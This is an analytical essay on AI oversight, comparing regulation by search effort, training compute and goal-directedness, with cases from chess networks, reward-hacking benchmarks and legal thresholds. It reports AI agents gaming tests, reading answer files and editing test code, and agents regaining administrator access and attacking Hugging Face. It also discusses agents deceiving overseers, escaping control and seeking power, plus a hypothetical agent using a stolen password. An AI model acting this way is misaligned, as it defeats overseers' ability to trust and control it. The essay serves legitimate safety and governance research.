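Any comparison between these cases has a selection problem, because people write up incidents and impressive successes but rarely searches where nothing unusual happened. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, so their collection can't show how often evolution finds exploits. OpenAI's agents worked on several other famous problems alongside Navier–Stokes. Those problems got much less attention, though they accounted for more than half of the roughly 300 billion tokens the agents produced.

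Incident records cannot show whether large searches are more dangerous than other runs unless the overseer also counts the runs without incidents. Suppose that 15 of 20 recorded incidents involved a large search. If 90% of all runs involve a large search, the incident rate for those runs is only a third of the rate for the others, even though they account for most of the incidents.

Large searches may also be easier to notice. In early July, the agents' heavy use of the shared service at OpenAI caused an outage that prompted a security investigation several days before the attack on Hugging Face. A single agent doing something similar might have gone undetected.

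But a large search leaves so many records that people may miss what is in them. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI services, which OpenAI provided for free, to analyse the July transcripts. They had to rely on AI agents that made mistakes, and they took a while to catch some of them. On their second visit to OpenAI, they had transcripts of only about 30% of the relevant activity. They got a nearly complete set on their third visit.

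Better incident records would solve only part of this problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should include and what information developers should keep for investigators. To compare rates, researchers would also need the number of candidates, the running time and the permissions for ordinary runs. iTnews reports that the UK Institute has scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed at the time. Such a scan could yield a rate. If the Institute also recorded how much each agent had searched, it could compare runs of the same model on the same task to check whether the rate rises with search.

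## Search done in training and search done in use

All three runs of the coding agent start from the same trained model, and a search produced that model. A language model consists largely of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts with one setting of these numbers, scores the model's outputs, and slightly adjusts every number in the direction that should improve the score. This method, called gradient descent, repeats the step many thousands of times. Training is a search over models because each setting is a candidate whose score guides the next one, and like the days-long run, it builds each candidate on the last.

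The results of this search stay in the model's parameters, so users get them without repeating the search. A rule that counts only the search done while a system is in use would miss this earlier search, as it would with the stored table of checkers moves.

### Chess without looking ahead

Chess shows how much of a search a network can store. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through continuations, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15 billion estimates would take a single processor about 24 years. The researchers then trained networks to predict these estimates from the position and the move alone.

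The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorisation can't explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

The network still fell well short of its teacher. These are ratings from a tournament between programs, which can't be compared with ratings against people:

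| System | Network without look-ahead | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, and its teacher Stockfish | 2299 | 2711 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 |

The figures for Leela and AlphaZero without search are for the part of each network that proposes moves. Stockfish would take about 91% of the points against the network trained on its output, according to the usual rating formula.

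Ruoss and colleagues' network scores every legal move, usually about 30, and plays the best one. This is a small search, although they say the network uses no explicit search. Leela's network rates all the moves in a single pass, so an overseer might count only one candidate, yet the two networks play almost equally well.

Researchers have since trained similar networks on newer engines. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes one that learned from Stockfish 17. But the strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a different scale again.

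A developer can also alternate between searching and storing the results in the network. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord describes how this worked in AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. The network guided a search through possible moves, and the two together played better than the network alone. The developers then trained the network to predict what the search would choose, a step called distillation. The improved network guided a stronger search, and the cycle repeated. After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The rating without search is roughly that of a human professional, and the network had started with no knowledge of Go.

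The company with the coding agent could do the same. Suppose it runs best-of-1,000 on many database tasks and trains the agent on the winners until a single run gives the same mix of results as the whole search. If exploits outscore honest work and, as before, make up one in 10,000 of the old agent's programs, the new agent produces an exploit in 9.5% of single runs. Ten runs of the new agent give a 63% chance of ending up with an exploit, the same as 10,000 runs of the old one. A rule that counted runs would treat the new agent's ten runs as a tiny search.

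### Do networks learn to search?

A trained network might also contain a search process of its own. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimizer, meaning an optimizer produced by another optimizer. They worried that it might pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. It could then search for ways to reach that goal without producing any candidates that an overseer could see.

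*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a post from 2022, disputes the main argument for expecting training to produce networks that search internally. The argument is that training tends to favor simple solutions, and a short procedure for finding good actions can be much simpler than a list of the right action for every situation. The post objects that this measures simplicity by a program's length and ignores its running time. The shortest program for sorting a list, for example, might shuffle it at random until it happens to be in order, which is extremely slow. A network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, so any computation it uses to compare options is unavailable for recognising a good one directly. Gradient descent might therefore produce a large collection of rules of thumb instead.

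The post makes an exception for problems such as random mazes, which have too few regularities for rules of thumb to help much. In the comments, the AI researcher John Wentworth replied that good search methods rarely list options one by one. He said they break problems into parts and use shortcuts that work on many kinds of problem, so they need not take much computation. Part of this dispute is about the word "search", which in the post means comparing many candidates and in Wentworth's reply means any general method for solving problems.

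Researchers now have direct evidence from inside networks, some of it from Leela. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, summarise experiments from 2024 in which researchers replaced the network's internal data about one square with data from a slightly different position. Replacing the data had an unusually large effect when the square was the one where the player's following move would land. Leela's network therefore takes at least some future moves into account when it chooses the current one.

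But Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzle positions in which an intermediate layer of the network had the correct move and the final output was different. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but later layers tended to replace sacrifices and attacks with safer moves. When the researchers adjusted the network to counter this tendency, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

Following one line of play is also different from comparing many. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced the computations behind several candidate moves in a newer Leela network and found that they ran largely in parallel. In one position, White had an immediate checkmate that even a search looking only one move ahead would have found. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and gave a pawn capture 35.8%.

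The clearest case of inner planning involves Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level impossible. This fits the post's exception for mazes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports signs that an agent nobody had programmed to plan used a search-like process and considered variations on its plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the planning mechanism of a Sokoban network in detail and concludes that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist.

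The evidence for planning in language models covers short distances. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that both causes it to write that word and shapes the text leading up to it. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly, but it did worse when the researchers switched off its internal features for "accountant".

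The same models rarely planned far ahead when they completed rhyming couplets, although Anthropic researchers had found such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, explain why such results are easy to overstate. They could predict the coming rhyme from the internal state of the larger models at the end of the first line. But when they replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, up to 63% of the time. The other models contained the information but didn't use it at that point.

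None of these methods measures how much a network searches internally. The amount per step is probably small, since a network does a fixed amount of computation for each move or token, and a model that plans one rhyme isn't comparing thousands of options. An overseer is therefore most likely to miss the search done during training.

### Training and exploit rates

Training can change how often a model cheats even when the amount of search in use stays the same. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models the same multi-step tasks, such as extracting records from logs or speeding up a program. Each model had 15 minutes per task and no retries. The tasks had honest solutions, but the models could also take shortcuts, such as reading a file of answers or inventing results that a checker would accept.

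The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples of good answers, took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained from the base model with reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the models differ in their whole later training, so Thaman treats the result as strong evidence of an association and does not attribute the entire difference to reinforcement learning.

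Neither training compute nor compute in use would have separated these models well, because they shared a base model, and therefore much of their training compute, and had the same time limit in use. Counting steps could even have been misleading. Solving one task honestly took about eight tool calls, but OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the answers and finished in two.

Exploit rates on the benchmark also depend heavily on the test environment. When Thaman removed access to unnecessary files, protected the scoring code and added stricter checks, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed.

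Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the cause in *Countdown-Code*. A model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it could edit both its solution and the program that tested it. Eight models received reinforcement learning that rewarded them only for passing the test. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the arithmetic.

The researchers then took models that had stayed honest and trained them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but 1.2% of these were cheats. After the same reinforcement learning as before, two of the models cheated in more than 96% of cases. Others cheated less than 20% of the time, and Llama3.1-8B almost never did.

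This experiment is a real case of the stored search in the database example. One model occasionally found an exploit, a filter based on test scores kept it, and further training made it another model's usual answer. An agent with an exploit rate of one in 10,000 would need best-of-n with about 32,000 runs to return an exploit 96% of the time, while the worst models in *Countdown-Code* reached that rate in a single attempt. The result for Llama3.1-8B shows that an overseer can't infer the exploit rate from the training method either, and has to measure it.

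### Training compute in law

Several legal regimes use training compute to decide which models need more attention. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). Developers of such models must evaluate and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission can also place a model in this category based on its capabilities, and can change the threshold. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the compute figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumes" suggests, because it gives regulators a definite cutoff.

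In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which used the same figure and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The bill would also have covered copies of such a model combined with other software, which could include a program that runs the model 1,000 times and picks the best result, but it would not have covered a smaller model in the same program. The governor vetoed the bill, partly over whether a threshold should depend on computation and cost or on a system's actual risks.

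Ansari finds that compute thresholds impose no duties based on inference, but the survey covers only three regimes: the EU's Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging, non-binding approach. It doesn't include laws passed by US states.

A model can also benefit from computation that was not part of its own training, as the chess network did from Stockfish's evaluations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that a developer who trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one may need only a tenth of the computation to reach similar capabilities. They found that neither the EU's Act nor the US order made clear how to count the original model's computation when that model was below the threshold. Counting only the computation used to train the new model could therefore understate its capabilities.

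### Converting inference into training

Ord argues that computation during use could undermine training thresholds altogether. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that each tenfold increase in inference compute has about the same effect as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is below the EU's threshold. By this rule, with 10,000 times the usual inference compute (four tenfold increases), it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷.

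This has limits, because many methods stop improving after a certain amount of computation, and the gains are largest on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. But the expense matters much less to someone who needs only a few very good answers than to a company serving millions of users. A training threshold could therefore miss the kind of large, occasional search that the company in the example runs.

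Pistillo and Villalobos propose to add the extra inference compute to the training total. They start from the amount of computation that a model of a given size normally uses to answer a request, and convert anything above it:

- For most tasks, 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount is worth about 100 times the training compute, and further increases add little.
- For mathematics and coding, 100,000 to 1 million times the normal amount is worth 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute.

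Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that normally uses about 10¹¹ per request, but that a developer runs with 10¹⁵. They count this as three tenfold increases and convert it to a hundredfold increase in training compute, which brings the total to 10²⁶, past the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The step is actually four tenfold increases, but the model would cross the threshold either way. Ord's rule gives about 10²⁶ for three increases and almost 10²⁷ for four. The agreement between the two conversions is less reassuring because both rely partly on the same 2023 analysis, which Villalobos co-wrote.

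Under the proposal, whether the coding agent crosses the threshold depends on what counts as a request. If the 1,000 runs are one request, the company has used 1,000 times the normal amount, and an agent trained with 10²⁴ operations would cross the threshold. If each run is a separate request, none uses more than normal and the total stays at 10²⁴. Pistillo and Villalobos probably intend the first reading, since some of their evidence comes from best-of-n, but their definition of inference compute "per request" allows the second.

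Ord raises a deeper problem with counting inference toward a threshold. Whether the rules apply would then depend on how somebody uses the model, whereas a developer can know before release whether its model exceeds a training threshold. The company's agent could be subject to the rules on a day when it runs 1,000 times and exempt on a day when it runs once. Ord suggests a lower training threshold for models trained specifically to benefit from a lot of inference compute, though he admits that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

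The conversion also counts search only as a source of capability. It would give the same total to a small model that searches and a large model that answers once if they scored equally on a capability test. But the small model's passing results could deserve less trust, as in *SpecBench*.

### Osogami's four objections

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) gives four reasons why inference compute is a poor basis for regulating advanced agents, and proposes limiting how long agents act without human involvement instead. Some of these objections apply equally to counting candidates or runs.

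**The effects of more inference are hard to predict.** Researchers have studied how performance grows with inference compute for only a few methods, and the growth depends heavily on the task and the model. The effect of generating more candidates is also hard to predict, as the math results with 512 candidates showed, so no fixed table can convert a number of candidates into a level of risk. A large number could still be a reason to look more closely, because the overseer would only need to know that the risk might have changed.

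Counting candidates has one practical advantage over counting operations. Osogami points out that inference costs vary greatly between models and that the effective amount of computation is hard to measure. A count of finished programs, by contrast, does not depend on the hardware. But one program might take a minute to write and another a day, so the count is useful mainly for comparing runs of the same system on similar tasks.

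**Several parties can search at the same time without knowing about each other.** Suppose 20 companies each run the coding agent 500 times on the same task, and one program in 10,000 is an exploit. Each company has about a 5% chance of ending up with an exploit, but the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. Osogami worries that one such exploit could be catastrophic for everybody. Measuring search or inference compute company by company would miss the combined risk.

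The objection is much weaker against a rule that a company sets for itself. The company can add up its own runs, and other companies' runs don't change the chance that its own database is an exploit. The objection is therefore more serious when the harm spreads beyond the company that ran the search.

**It is often unclear where one run ends and another begins.** An agent can save its results for a later run, and another agent can use them without knowing where they came from. In the July incident at OpenAI, for example, agents regained administrator access with material left by earlier agents. If someone stops the company's days-long run on Friday and starts a new one on Monday from the latest version, a count that restarts on Monday would leave out most of the search behind the final program.

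This objection applies at least as strongly to measuring search effort as to measuring inference compute. The company could reduce the problem by recording which files each run started from and adding the earlier totals. It can't do that for code or advice the agent finds online, because nobody knows how much search went into those.

Some systems keep learning while people use them. An agent might find a good sequence of steps by searching, then train itself to produce the whole sequence in one go. Osogami notes that such an agent could reason at a high level with little computation. This is the AlphaGo Zero cycle continued after release. Any measure based only on current search fails here, because the amount of search falls as the agent becomes more capable. Adding the later training to the training total would show that something had changed, but not whether the agent had learned a better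 way to build databases or a better way to cheat. To find out, the company would have to repeat its tests of single runs after each round of learning, including tests the agent hadn't trained on.

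## Goal-directedness and persistence

A chess program compares a huge number of moves but does nothing to stop somebody from switching it off. An agent that looks for a way around a blocked permission may need only a few attempts to do real damage. If the danger comes mainly from pursuing a goal, overseers would do better to measure how persistently a system pursues its goal than how much it searches.

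### Measuring pursuit from behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in crediting a system with goals when this helps to predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The calculation has four steps:

1. Suppose that the system has a certain goal, written as a utility function that gives each outcome a value.
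2. Work out how a system with that goal would behave at every level of competence, from choosing at random to choosing perfectly. At each level, assume the most random behaviour that achieves that average utility, so that the prediction assumes nothing else about the system.
3. Find the level that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats every action as equally likely.

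For a single decision, step 2 makes the probability of each action proportional to *e* raised to the power of *β* times the action's expected utility, where *β* stands for the degree of rationality. At *β* = 0 the system chooses at random, and as *β* rises it chooses the best action more reliably.

In the paper's example, a piece of cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability. The mouse can tell where it is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Suppose that getting the cheese is worth +1 to the mouse and missing it is worth −1. The predicted chance of going towards the cheese is then

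*e*^β / (*e*^β + *e*^−β),

which equals 80% when *β* = ln 2, or about 0.69. The accuracy of this prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's actual move:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Treating both moves as equally likely gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum, and one that moved at random would score zero. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the MEG, because the best-fitting *β* halves. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because assuming it avoids cheese predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

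MEG is closely related to optimization power. The perfect mouse has 1 bit of optimization power because it reaches the better of two equally likely outcomes, and its MEG of 0.69 nats is also 1 bit. The two measures differ when the mouse makes mistakes. The mouse that reaches its goal 80% of the time averages 0.8 bits of optimization power but has a MEG of only 0.28 bits, because knowing its goal is much less useful for predicting its next move.

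The score also grows with the number of decisions. Ten choices like the mouse's would score 1.9, because they provide ten times as much evidence of a goal. The coding agent's days-long run could therefore score higher than a short run just because it contains more decisions, so an overseer comparing the two would have to correct for this.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated agent that crosses a windy grid of 40 squares beside a cliff. The best possible agent scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when it was any of four, since more kinds of behaviour succeed at an easier goal. When the calculation could fit any utility function over positions, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal than the official one explained its behaviour better. In a related experiment, an agent that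 acted at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 on the official goal, but about 26 when the calculation could fit any goal. An overseer who tests for one particular goal could therefore find little evidence of it in an agent that occasionally acts at random, even though the agent is clearly pursuing some goal.

### Why a lookup table can match a planner

MEG depends only on how likely the system is to take each action in each situation, so more search raises it only when the search changes behaviour. A mouse that imagines both moves and compares the results scores 0.69, and so does a mouse that follows a table with two entries, "cheese on the left, go left" and "cheese on the right, go right". If the program the company receives counts as the decision, the old coding agent with best-of-1,000 would also score the same as the retrained agent that produces the same mix of programs in a single run.

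This is an advantage if the overseer cares about what a system does and not how it does it. But the goal-directedness score depends on what counts as part of the system. A single run is equally goal-directed whether the company starts only that run or all 1,000. The whole procedure, including the line of code that keeps the best program, behaves much more as if it were pursuing a high test score than any single run does.

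The overseer must also decide which outcomes to measure. If a system's own actions count as outcomes, any system that never varies its response gets the maximum score, because its goal could have been to do exactly what it did. Hanson's objection to optimization power is the same, and it is why MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. Leaving out an outcome causes the opposite error, so an overseer who tracks only an agent's test score could miss that the agent is collecting passwords.

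Even when the overseer has chosen the right outcomes, measuring goal-directedness takes more than records of past behaviour. It also requires running other patterns of behaviour in the same environment, which may take too much computation if the environment is large. The task is easier when an agent's actions can affect a distant outcome only through some earlier state of the world, because a theorem shows that the agent is then at least as goal-directed towards the earlier state. The overseer can therefore look for evidence of a plan for next week in how the agent's actions affect tomorrow.

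### Is goal-directedness a fact about the system?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Much of their case depends on how finely people describe goals. A tennis player who wants to win may play exactly like one who wants to win within a certain number of minutes. "Make the tests pass" and "build a working database" may predict the coding agent's behaviour equally well until it finds an exploit, and the company needs to know which one describes the agent before then. The company can test the agent in situations where the two goals call for different actions, such as when it has access to a folder that contains the expected answers. That would distinguish these two goals, though not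 every pair that somebody could describe.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples are less convincing. They point out that if there is no cheese, a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one searching for cheese, so the definition seems to make every agent goal-directed towards things it cannot affect. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero in such cases. Rajcic and Søgaard respond in a footnote that zero is then also the highest possible score. This is true, but an overseer would still correctly read the zero as no evidence of a goal.

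Their objection about groups is more serious for current systems. When two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MEG assumes a single agent in an environment that does not respond strategically, but in the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents used and extended one another's work.

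Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether goals can be detected inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from each network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for such a method to work, but acknowledge that the classifier's limitations might be to blame. The result is weak evidence about large language models, because researchers usually examine those models' internal activity while they work, not their stored parameters.

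The two sides are closer than the critique's title suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if people state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings, and MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a chosen set of outcomes provides. Researchers have since continued this work. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of a model's behaviour in altered environments with analysis of its internal activity.

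Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations and record features such as persistence, without first deciding what goals the agents have. The company could do this with its coding agent by making a task impossible and recording what it does next.

### Regulating agency

Persistence is one of the three features that Boddy and Joseph want regulators to measure. They define it as continuing to pursue a goal despite obstacles, by changing strategy when the first approach fails. The other two are preference rigidity, which is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks, and independent operation, which is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking a person. They present the list as a starting point and do not claim it is complete.

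Boddy and Joseph propose to read these features from inside the model with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to recognise a property from a weighted sum of a network's internal signals. In 2024, other researchers used probes to detect and change a chatbot's internal estimates of a user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph would train theirs on multi-step tasks that call for different amounts of each feature.

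The probes would also control the agent through "agency sliders". One probe supplies a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to, for example, more persistence. While the model runs, software adds or subtracts some of that direction, adjusting the amount until a second probe gives the desired reading. An agent in critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and little independence but high persistence, for reliability. A research assistant might have more independence.

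With such readings, regulators could require tests before release, set different limits for different industries, and ban systems above a fixed ceiling. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings.

Boddy and Joseph proposed the sliders without building or testing them. They expect probes to resist deception better than monitoring of outputs, because an agent can control its words more easily than its internal activity. That is plausible but unproven. The experiments on rhyming couplets showed that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. Boddy and Joseph would guard against this by choosing the layers where changing the activity affects behaviour most. A developer could also train a model until its probe readings fell below the legal limit, without making it less persistent.

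Companies pay for persistence against bugs, but an overseer needs to know which obstacles the agent treats as final. Even an accurate measure of persistence would not show this. Suppose the coding agent lacks permission to open a file it needs. One version tries 30 changes to its own program, then reports the problem. Another finds a colleague's password on its third attempt and uses it. The first has searched more, and both have adapted to an obstacle, but only the second has bypassed a deliberate restriction.

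In the database example, a measure of persistence would single out the days-long run. The 1,000 independent runs keep trying as a group, but no single agent among them persists.

### Agents that nobody should build

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that oversight will not be enough for the most capable agents. If an AI's objective is to maximise a reward that people might withhold, and it plans over long periods far better than people can, it has a strong incentive to remove them from the process when it gets the chance. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, however developers trained them.

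Cohen and colleagues also think that tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI still weaker than people would do better to hide its goals until it could achieve them. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that developers should not be allowed to build such agents and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

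Tests can still be informative about today's agents, since agents attacked real targets during tests in July 2026. The argument concerns agents that plan much better than those did, for which a clean test result would be weaker evidence. In practice, it is hard to decide when an agent becomes capable enough to prohibit if testing cannot settle the question. The number of candidates would not help, because a thousand short runs could involve no long-term planning, while a single run could involve planning years ahead.

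### Scientist AI

The best-known alternative to building such agents is a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals of its own, and its only actions would be answers to questions.

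The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability of an answer. If an engineer asked whether a software patch would crash a server, the system would give a probability but would not install or reject the patch itself.

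Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness differently from MEG, calling a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, whereas a classifier trained only to match its data has no such preference. But we could predict the classifier's answers very well by supposing that it "wants" to be accurate, so it could have a high MEG with accuracy as the goal. Anyone drafting a law to restrict goal-directed systems would have to specify which definition they were using.

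Bengio and colleagues also expect more computation to make a Scientist AI safer, contrary to the usual worry. Its training is supposed to have a single correct solution, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. A rule that became stricter with search effort would work against this improvement.

The system is also meant to average over explanations instead of keeping the one with the best score. Suppose it considers 100 equally plausible explanations of what a command does. Under 98 of them, the chance of harm is 20%, and under the other two, which are wrong, it is zero. The average is 19.6%. A search that kept the most reassuring explanation would put the chance at zero.

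Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) later made a more formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so it creates no direct pressure to mislead. To be dangerous, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If a disaster required 20 particular underestimates, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the probability of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. However, a single flaw in the data could cause all 20 at once. The actual proof relies on assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous predictors are.

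The 2026 argument has other acknowledged limits. It does not cover honest mistakes caused by missing data or deliberate misuse by people. One essential component, which has to separate facts from mere claims, exists only as a list of requirements.

Companies that build agents anyway could use a Scientist AI as a guardrail. The agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the chance of harm, and software blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The agent's search matters again here, because if the guardrail misses one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that submits 1,000 different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent, with additional defences while it runs. A limit on rejected proposals would help too. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats a Scientist AI as a complement to independent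 verification and operational controls.

Bengio and colleagues admit that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. They say that preventing this will take laws and treaties as well as technical measures.

### Danger without an agent

Removing an AI's goals adds little safety, according to *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a post by a writer known as Veedrac. In its story, a very capable text predictor has no goals, makes no long-term plans and remembers nothing between answers. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model supplies a short script. The script prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it to write a program for each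 idea, and runs all the programs.

The script is a simple agent, although the model had no goal of creating one. It is only an effective answer to the question. The user in the story reads the script but does not run it. If the user had run it, it might have crashed or placed a dozen orders. In the most extreme version, the programs begin to improve the script, record one another's results and shut down the less efficient branches.

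Veedrac then considers some obvious restrictions. If the model may not write code that calls itself, it can recommend calling a different model. If it may only advise on how to run a paperclip factory, sufficiently good advice could include technology that is dangerous in anybody's hands. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from extremely good answers to broad questions, and that agents are just the most effective tool such answers are likely to involve.

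Veedrac says the post's concern is how good the result is, not the search for it, though some readers take the post as a warning about search. The model produces the script in a single answer, so nothing would look unusual under a rule that counted candidates until somebody ran the script, which itself performs a search.

One of several objections in the comments was that most extremely optimized results are harmless. A measurement of a piece of wood to the nearest atom, for example, is only a number on paper. Veedrac replied that the measurement is harmless because the question leaves so little room for different answers. This suggests that the range of possible answers matters more than the amount of search, since even a long search can only find answers within that range.

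Another reader argued that planning and acting cannot be separated, because an agent has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan. Veedrac answered that the model in the story supplies each step on demand, and that thinking of a good next step is different from taking it. The reader also felt that the post was more of a story than an argument. That seems fair, because it describes a possible route to disaster without showing that a real model would be likely to take it. The route also requires somebody to run the code, but this is less of a safeguard than it was, because many companies now let agents run the code they write without approving each step.

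Veedrac agrees with Bengio and colleagues that a system without goals can become part of an agent, but they disagree about how much protection comes from limiting a system to honest predictions. Suppose the company asks a Scientist AI how likely each of 1,000 programs is to pass every test, and keeps the program with the highest probability. Even if every prediction is honest, that program could be a table of memorised answers, because the company's own rule selects only for passing the tests.

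But the company could also ask how likely each program is to answer a new query correctly, and an honest predictor would give the table a very low probability. Honest prediction therefore helps protect against any harm that somebody thinks to ask about. This protection is weaker when the candidates are broad plans instead of database programs, because plans can go wrong in many more ways.

### How breadth and pursuit combine

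The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, lists the conditions for an AI to "go rogue", or seek power in ways people did not intend. The AI must be able to plan, and its plans must drive what it does. It must care about outcomes far enough ahead for the power to be useful, so an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to benefit from extra computers. It must also judge going rogue to be better than its best alternative.

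One of the conditions is that the plans the AI considers in its search include a rogue option. An AI that would take such an option but never thinks of it does not go rogue, and neither does one that thinks of it and rejects it.

A simple calculation shows how the two requirements interact. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is a rogue plan, and that the AI considers plans independently of one another. The chance that it goes rogue is the chance that it considers at least one such plan, multiplied by the chance that it then chooses to go rogue:

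| Chance of choosing a rogue plan once considered | 100 plans considered | 10,000 plans considered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 32% |

A hundredfold increase in search makes a rogue outcome about 63 times as likely, unless the AI would never choose one. The relevant measure of search is the number of different plans the AI considers.

The table probably understates the effect of search, because a broader search can also make going rogue more attractive. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who thinks about stealing $10 million from her company. She has a 50% chance of failing, she would have to lie, and even if she succeeded she would have to live under a false identity. These are good reasons not to steal the money, but if she considered enough schemes, she might find one that avoided most of these problems. Similarly, an AI that compares thousands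 of plans is more likely to find one that would probably succeed without breaking any of the rules it has learned to follow.

Pursuing a goal can also lead an AI to search more. *Agents are dangerous*, a page about the theory of agents, cites agents' ability to give themselves more optimization power as a major reason for concern. A coding agent pursuing a higher score might start extra copies of itself or find more computers to run on. The search would then be much larger than the one the company approved.

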